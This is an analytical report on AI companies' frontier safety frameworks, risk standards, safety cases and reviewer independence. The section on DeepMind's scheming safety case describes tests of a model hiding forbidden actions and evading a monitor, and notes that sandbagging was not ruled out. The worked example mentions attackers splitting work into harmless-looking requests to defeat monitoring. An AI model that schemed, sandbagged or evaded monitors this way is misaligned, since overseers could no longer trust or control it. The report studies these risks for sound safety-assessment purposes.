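| Absolute | Chance of a disaster with the model's help is at most 1 in 10,000 a year | 10 in 10,000 | Fails |
| Marginal | Total risk rises by at most 2% | Rises by 1% | Passes |
| Comparative | Expected lives saved exceed expected lives lost | 50 saved, 1 lost | Passes |

Whether a model passes a marginal standard depends on what rivals do. If rivals improved their safeguards so much that attackers could no longer switch to their models, and the existing risk fell to 20 in 10,000, the new model would add its full 10 in 10,000 and raise the total by half. It would then fail without having changed. Marginal standards also let risk build up. If eight companies in turn each raise the total by 5%, it ends up 48% higher without anyone breaking a 5% limit.

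A comparative standard relies on an estimate of the benefits, which usually comes from the company that wants to release the model. The people who benefit may not be the ones at risk, either. An absolute standard avoids both problems, but it can block a model even when withholding it would make almost no difference. It also works best with a numerical limit, like those in regulators' safety goals for nuclear reactors, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe in its policy.

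### What the companies' frameworks require

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe risk, which looks like an absolute standard without a numerical limit. The rule applies once a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Staff set a minimum score for each safeguard. They can argue that attackers won't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would stop them in time, or that the people with access can be trusted. The evidence might include how much effort testers need to find a jailbreak, or how quickly the company fixes a known one.

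OpenAI sets these standards itself. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept residual risk. That person also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and may decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision, but OpenAI's framework gives nobody outside the company that power. The same process applies to changes to the framework.

In 2025, OpenAI had not worked out which safeguards would be enough for models at Critical, its highest risk level. Its rule was to halt further development until it had, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026, saying the existing one no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated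 Astra Critical. The company therefore had to decide what that level required when it already had a model there, which a policy written in advance is supposed to prevent.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines all three kinds of standard. In its regular risk reports, the company must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it relies partly on the marginal argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, it must also compare its abilities and safeguards with theirs. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, normally approve the report. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The trust is a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors.

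Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark abilities that could heighten the risk of severe harm if the company took no measures against it. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), announcing the third version of the company's framework, explain that staff review a safety case before releasing a model externally if it has reached a relevant level. The review must show how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

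In the original version of its Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, Meta started from specific catastrophes and asked whether a model would make them possible. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of these catastrophes and Meta could not mitigate the risk, it would stop developing the model. If a model gave attackers significant help but not enough to carry out the whole plan, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. The word "uniquely" makes the first threshold a test of marginal risk, so a model that only matches what attackers can get elsewhere does not meet it.

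| Company and version | What triggers the standard | What meets it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Chief executive or a delegate; board can reverse |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research | Risk report, with a "strong argument" as the recommended standard for the industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust in some cases |
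| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical Capability Levels | Safety case showing manageable risk | Company governance bodies |
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant or unique help towards a listed catastrophe | Safeguards that reduce risk to moderate | Company leadership |

All four companies can change their own rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Some governments now require developers to publish a framework. OpenAI wrote a separate document to meet this requirement in May 2026, but it still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

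OpenAI and Anthropic have partly protected their thresholds from rising background risk by using fixed baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices in biology compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons makes the comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A company that used this year's rival models as its baseline could conclude that each new model added little risk, even as all of them became more dangerous. OpenAI still considers rivals' current models later, when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

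### Anthropic's move from fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic built its first policy, published in September 2023, on if-then commitments. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and models with more dangerous abilities needed a higher level. If Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The last policy of this kind, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if its abilities were well short of the relevant thresholds or the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

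These commitments had some effect. Explaining its later rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says they led it to develop better classifiers for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. However, Anthropic had defined only the lower levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

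Anthropic also loosened some requirements. In October 2024, it replaced preset tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from the thresholds, and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes that it had recently missed the three-month deadline by three days. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this, and that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the requirement did not bind Anthropic tightly, because the company could narrow it just as it came into force.

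The full rewrite came on 24 February 2026. One of Anthropic's reasons was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

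Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that it might be unable to meet alone. For example, the research organisation RAND has described a security level meant to stop the most capable state hackers, which it considers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

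Anthropic split its policy into two columns, one listing what it plans to do whatever its competitors do and the other what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, it recommends that the industry make a strong argument that such teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require much stronger security, and safeguards that even well-resourced attackers can't reliably defeat. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. The two columns make it unusually easy to see the gap between what the company plans to do and what it considers adequate for safety.

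Requiring a "strong argument" is more flexible than requiring a list of controls, since a developer can use whatever evidence fits the model. It is also harder to enforce, because experts may disagree about whether an argument is strong, while an outsider with access can check whether a company has installed a particular control. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the arguments of all relevant developers. Until then, its own executives normally decide whether its risk assessment is adequate.

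The company's other plans are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Non-binding goals can therefore lead to useful work, at least when the company knows how to achieve them, but they provide less protection when safety would require it to give something up.

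### When a rival is less careful

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

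This argument is sound only if other developers would continue at about the same speed, and if Anthropic's presence among the leading developers reduces risk by more than its models add. The first condition is plausible, because rivals were releasing frontier models within weeks of each other by autumn 2026. The second is much harder to check, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing it.

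Critics replied that Anthropic had withdrawn a promise people relied on. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, says the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else releases such models first. Its author reports that many close observers consider this a broken commitment, and that some now see no value in any AI company's safety promises. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he admitted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

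Karnofsky is right that the earlier policy allowed this. But the critics still have a point, because a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when its rivals are pressing ahead. People who relied on the promise expected it to hold in that situation.

Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. These conditions will rarely hold, because leading developers usually have similar capabilities and the second commitment doesn't apply if even one competitor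 with such a model can't make the argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

Since April 2025, OpenAI has also allowed itself to lower its requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

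The public announcement is valuable because it prevents a company from quietly weakening its safeguards to match a rival's. But staying more protective than the worst developer is a weak requirement. If a rival's safeguards stop 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 99%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 51% and still meet it. The condition about overall risk has to prevent this, but it is a marginal standard, which considers only the risk OpenAI would add, so it becomes easier to meet as the rival's model does more damage.

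Companies have since shown that they can slow down on their own for short periods. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety researchers and advocates, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

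A rise in the share price is weak evidence about the long-term cost, and six weeks is very different from the open-ended pause that Anthropic's original policy could have required. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants rules that would block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for collective action by the leading companies, combined with government measures. Both companies want a shared limit because neither will accept an unconditional one alone.

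### A threshold that counts forecasts

Most thresholds concern what a model can already do. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also covers what the company expects, because progress could accelerate faster than anyone can build safeguards.

Anthropic would reach this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It could also reach the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI. In that case, it must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

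"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two normal years bring an 81-fold improvement, so doubling the rate means achieving 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold. Making researchers twice as productive might not double the rate, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

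OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement also has an early indicator, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The other indicator is that models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. At OpenAI's example speed of four weeks per generation, the company would build about three generations of models in three months before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. A standard that counts forecasts as evidence avoids this delay.

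In early November 2026, Anthropic told potential investors in its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it told them that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and its forecast for future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had reported in a system card dated the day before that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card covered a single model, while the statement to investors concerned the company's direction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

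Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its recommendation for the industry is that a developer at this point should have a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state, or the developer's own chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes research into stronger security, detailed records of its AI development, systematic alignment tests and externally reviewed risk reports, but does not guarantee a particular level of safety. Anthropic also defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses this threshold, so a finding about future models leaves it unclear whether the rules for highly capable models apply to any of its current ones.

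A forecast is also easy to dispute and hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, conceding that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Since the July change, the threshold does not apply if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall rate of progress constant. That fits Anthropic's aim of detecting runaway acceleration, but it also means a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

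### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

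The researchers mainly found that companies generally did not set numerical limits on acceptable risk or say which abilities would make them pause development, and that they did not search systematically for unknown risks. The researchers graded the companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. They did this before Anthropic rewrote its policy, but their main findings also apply to the new version.

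Unless a company sets a limit, it cannot prove that its safeguards are sufficient, however well it measures them. OpenAI reported that 8.5% of jailbreak attempts on Astra succeeded in one set of tests, but readers can't tell whether that is low enough without knowing what rate would be too high. Describing risk in words leaves the same uncertainty. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and widespread undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". One reader might take that to mean a chance of 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000, a 500-fold difference in the risk they think Anthropic has accepted.

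## Safety cases as arguments for deployment

Google DeepMind's policy calls for a safety case once a model reaches certain thresholds, and Anthropic recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Older industries have spent decades working out what such an argument should contain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that sectors such as energy and transport traditionally relied on detailed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that the rules didn't encourage companies to examine thoroughly how their systems might fail.

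A safety case puts the burden on the developer to show that a system is safe enough to deploy. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, partly because rare accidents are hard to study, but Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective.

### What goes into one

The top claim of a safety case is that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The setting includes who has access, which tools the model can use and which safeguards are running. The developer also has to define "safe enough". In an illustrative case by Buhl and colleagues, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in 10 million a year.

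A safety case supports its top claim with sub-claims that together imply it, and supports each sub-claim with evidence. The developer must also explain why the evidence is sufficient. A low score on a hacking test, for example, supports a claim about real attacks only if a model that fails the test would also fail against a real target.

The case also lists its assumptions. Buhl and colleagues' example allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, after which the developer has to write a new case. The developer should also look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, such as a test that was too easy. It should either answer them or record the remaining risk and explain why it accepts that risk.

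A developer can argue that a weak model isn't capable of serious harm, but for a more capable model it has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model won't use its dangerous abilities. OpenAI has rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so it can no longer argue that Astra is incapable of serious harm in that area.

### An example for vetted users

Suppose a company wants to give 200 vetted organisations hosted access to a cybersecurity model for six months. It will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses the model for an attack that causes over $1 billion in damage. The top claim of its safety case is that the release stays within this limit. This safety case covers only misuse, so the company would need another for harm that the model might cause on its own initiative.

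The company estimates that each organisation has a 1% chance of producing one attempt at such an attack, by a dishonest employee or someone who steals an account. That makes two expected attempts across all the organisations. An attempt that nobody stops has a 1 in 20 chance of doing that much damage, and monitoring misses 1 attempt in 200. Multiplying 2 by 1/20 and 1/200 gives a risk of 1 in 2,000, which is half the limit.

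| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Total risk if the sub-claim is badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of organisations produce an attempt | Identity checks and security requirements | Thieves target members because they have access | 1 in 400, if 5% do |
| 1 in 20 unstopped attempts succeeds | Trials with expert attackers | Real attackers have more time than the experts did | 1 in 400, if 1 in 4 does |
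| Monitoring stops 199 attempts in 200 | Attacks staged by testers | Attackers split the work into harmless-looking requests | About 1 in 10, if it stops none |

Any of these errors would break the limit, but the sub-claim about monitoring matters most. The other two estimates could easily be a few times too low, while a single overlooked technique could make monitoring useless against every attacker who knows it. This sub-claim also takes a lot of testing to support. By the rule of three, monitoring would have to catch all of 600 staged attacks to show that it misses no more than 1 in 200, and the staged attacks would have to resemble the ones that real attackers invent.

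### Allowing for a flawed argument

The 1 in 2,000 figure is the risk if the company's argument is right, but the argument may be wrong. Strigini allowed for that possibility when estimating the risk of a mission, and Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg give a general formula for it in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability of the disaster is:

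P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, which is the figure a safety case normally reports. P(X|not A) is the probability if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a developer argues that a system's risk is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total risk is then about one in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.01), or 10,000 times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Halving the chance of a flaw would therefore halve the total, while lowering the claim to one in a trillion would hardly change it.

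The same calculation undermines the safety case for the vetted users. If there is a 10% chance that monitoring stops nothing, the overall risk rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 100, ten times the limit. To stay within the limit, the company would have to be about 99.5% sure that monitoring works as claimed.

Both of the added numbers are hard to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the risk may be low even if the argument fails. But leaving this part of the formula out means treating the argument as certain, which is rarely justified for a new kind of system.

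### DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

In May 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by Mary Phuong published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's newest models. The safety case addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Proving that a model has the right goals is very hard, so the team argued instead that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".

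The team first argued that a scheming model inside the company would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One was stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. The other was at least basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to use facts about itself and its setting to pursue its goals. The team then argued that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

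The evidence came from 5 tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to do something forbidden and then hide that it had done so. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would not detect it. The team counted the model as lacking top human-level stealth if it did worse than people on the same tasks. For situational awareness, the team set a threshold pass rate. In most of those tests, the model could finish its task only by realising that it had to change a configuration file.

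The team concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming when used inside the company, and expected this to hold for immediate successors within four months. It also published the tests and listed several reasons its argument might fail, including that the human comparison groups were small and that a model might act too fast for human overseers to keep up.

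### What outside reviewers found

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument as if a deployment depended on it. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. They then checked the logic of each step, worked out for themselves how severe harm could occur, weighed the test evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original conclusion is not justified. The reviewers worked from public documents, except that DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

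The reviewers found the top claim too vague to assess. The DeepMind team had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of over $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The team also had not said whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain products with billions of users.

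The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires great stealth. Their main counter-example was CrowdStrike's faulty update, which caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone without anyone hiding anything. They also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both cases were accidents, so they don't show that a deliberate saboteur would succeed. But the CrowdStrike case does refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and DeepMind's argument depended on that claim.

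The tests covered less than one would expect from their number. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests were variations on the configuration-file problem, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the conclusion. In another, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, which was, if anything, evidence against the conclusion. The team had also mostly tested the model by itself. The reviewers' diagram of a realistic internal deployment had 11 components, including the model, memory, tools, access controls and human reviewers. Memory could give a model knowledge of its surroundings that it had failed to work out in a test, and a series of harmless-looking actions could add up to something no single check would catch.

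Overall, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities being tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They also noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The reviewers did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and none of this shows that it was. They couldn't tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy it. The model's published documentation cites the case and reports that the model stayed below the alert threshold, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The gaps the reviewers found, such as the lack of a full description of the deployment, are serious if DeepMind relied on the case, but much of what was missing was not yet necessary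 if the case was only a research exercise. A company can easily prevent this confusion by stating on the first page which decision a safety case supports.

Timing was also a problem, because DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for about four months and one round of review took three. The reviewers point out that developers will meanwhile be adding some of the abilities that the case relied on the model lacking, because planning, creativity and an understanding of its situation all make a model more useful. But the reviewers noticed many of the problems on first reading, so a developer in close contact with them could learn within days that a case needs more work.

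### Why borrowing the method is difficult

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, argue in their March 2026 paper that the problem goes beyond any one case. They say AI researchers have borrowed the name and prestige of safety cases but left out much of the practice. Engineers in established industries start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system, but in much of the AI literature, researchers start with a finished model and ask whether tests have found anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, with testing as only one of many steps.

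Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how AI researchers construct their arguments. In one published example, evidence is attached directly to a claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in DeepMind's case. Feakins and colleagues add that AI researchers can't cite the success of safety cases in other fields as a reason to use them unless they adopt the methods that made safety cases useful there.

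The criticism is strongest where developers have choices during training. For example, a company that removes material on dangerous pathogens from its training data has better grounds for saying that its model can't help build a weapon than one that only tests the finished model. But the comparison with engines is limited, because engineers specify what each part of an engine does, while AI developers set up a training process and then have to find out what it has produced. Developers therefore still need to test the model, however good their records of training are.

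Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, then argue that it is safe under specified conditions, usually assuming that people use it as intended. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that these steps immediately raise unsolved scientific questions when the system is a highly capable AI. Even for current models, it is unclear whether the boundary should include the tools that a user connects, and a case that assumed nobody would misuse the model would leave out one of the main dangers.

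OpenAI acknowledges in its guidelines of 28 September 2026 that it cannot yet meet the standard of older industries. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is harder to make them rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". In other words, a more capable model may do things that its developers neither planned nor saw in the previous model, so they can't simply extend the previous model's safety case to cover it.

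### The Nimrod: a safety case that assumed safety

A safety case can fail badly, even in aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, had compiled a safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case was meant to find dangers like this one. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

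The Nimrod Review found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so the safety case became an exercise in documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. QinetiQ signed off the work when it should not have.

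Feakins and colleagues call this kind of failure "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already think. AI companies face the same temptation, and probably more commercial pressure, since a team writing a safety case a week before launch knows its colleagues hope the case will support deployment.

### Reforms

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house, and he recommended an independent airworthiness authority for the armed forces. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases. A new name would not have made anyone at BAE Systems close the open hazards, but the idea behind it is sound, because people look harder for a flaw when asked to find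 one than when asked to confirm that there isn't one.

Barrett and colleagues apply this idea through their counter-cases. They also recommend that developers describe the whole deployed system to reviewers and specify what would invalidate the case, such as a model update, a jump in ability or a wider group of users. When evidence must stay confidential, they suggest that the developer disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, if possible, show it to trusted reviewers. They want evidence about the organisation itself too, because product tests can't show whether staff will respond to an alarm. Feakins and colleagues would start earlier, with a systematic search for hazards that continues from design until the developer retires the system.

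OpenAI's guidelines adopt several of these ideas. They apply to training runs, so teams must make the safety argument well before anyone considers release. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how the process is supposed to work. After a team writes a safety case, someone else writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, the company must begin a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

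The dissent report directly addresses the complacency behind the Nimrod case, and the plan to pause gives a defeater practical consequences. But everyone the guidelines list as having a veto works for OpenAI. The company was still implementing the guidelines when it published them, so there is no record yet of a dissent report stopping a run.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) opposes a proposal to make companies halt development if outside auditors find their safety cases unconvincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects that auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, and would probably approve dangerous models under pressure to keep AI progress going. He also points out that restricting deployment would not prevent the theft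 of a model or the methods used to build it. As a stopgap, he would prefer direct limits, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research.

Westover's objection to weak arguments depends on how auditors behave. If the developer has the burden of proof and no convincing case exists, an auditor who applied the rule strictly would refuse approval, and the dangerous model would not be deployed. QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case shows that an independent adviser can fail to refuse. Barrett and colleagues called DeepMind's case incomplete, but they had no power over whether Google used the model.

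## How review and deliberation produce confidence and how they fail

Companies usually ask several people to judge a safety case before anyone acts on it. Five approvals feel more reassuring than one, but they may be little more reliable if all five reviewers used the same evidence.

### When agreement is evidence

An approval is informative only if the reviewer would probably have objected to an unsafe system. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones. An approval from this reviewer triples the odds that a system is safe, while one from a reviewer who approves everything leaves the odds unchanged.

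If five reviewers like this made their mistakes independently, all five would approve an unsafe system only 0.2% of the time. But reviewers inside a company usually read the same report. If one unsafe system in ten has a flaw that the report leaves out, nobody who relies on the report can catch it, and up to 10% of unsafe systems could get through no matter how many reviewers there are.

Suppose n reviewers each estimate a system's risk, and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r. If each estimate has variance σ², their average has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

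n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 count for 5/3, or about 1.7.

| Correlation between errors | 5 reviewers count for | 20 reviewers count for | Upper limit, however many reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Lowering the correlation is therefore often more useful than adding people. Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.25 count for 2.5 independent reviewers, which is more than any number of reviewers with a correlation of 0.5. The formula is only a rough guide for release decisions, because the true risk rarely becomes known, so nobody can measure r. It also assumes that errors scatter around the truth. If every reviewer is too optimistic for the same reason, their average will be too.

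Reviewers are less likely to make the same errors when they use separate evidence. One might run new tests while another reads records of staff use and a third tries to defeat the monitoring. This work takes time, and a short deadline, such as the 24 hours Anthropic allowed for its first review of Mythos Preview, leaves little time for it.

Review also gives more confidence when the reviewers' incentives differ from the developer's. Anthropic wants the outside reviewers of its risk reports to have reasons to be candid, so it excludes teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

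Reviewers should also write down their judgments before they discuss them. Otherwise, the first person to speak, or the most senior, can influence everyone else. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's scheming case recorded their doubts separately for this reason.

Unlike a vote, a written judgment can also assess a conclusion separately from the evidence for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* agreed with Anthropic that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found that Anthropic's report did not give enough evidence to establish this.

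### What discussion adds

Discussion tends to make people's errors more alike. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested whether it is therefore safer to forbid discussion, using 5,180 people at a live event. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each of eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight again individually.

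The average of four groups' answers after discussion had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers. On questions the groups had not discussed, the crowd's error fell by less than 3% when people answered again, so a second chance to think does not explain the improvement. The groups also did better than seven simple rules for combining their members' first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. In a smaller laboratory version, participants mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

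Answers became more alike within each group, but the groups moved further apart. Combining answers from more groups therefore cancelled out more errors, and produced 26% less error on average than combining the same number of answers from fewer groups. For a company, this suggests having two or three small panels discuss a release separately and then comparing their conclusions, instead of holding one large meeting.

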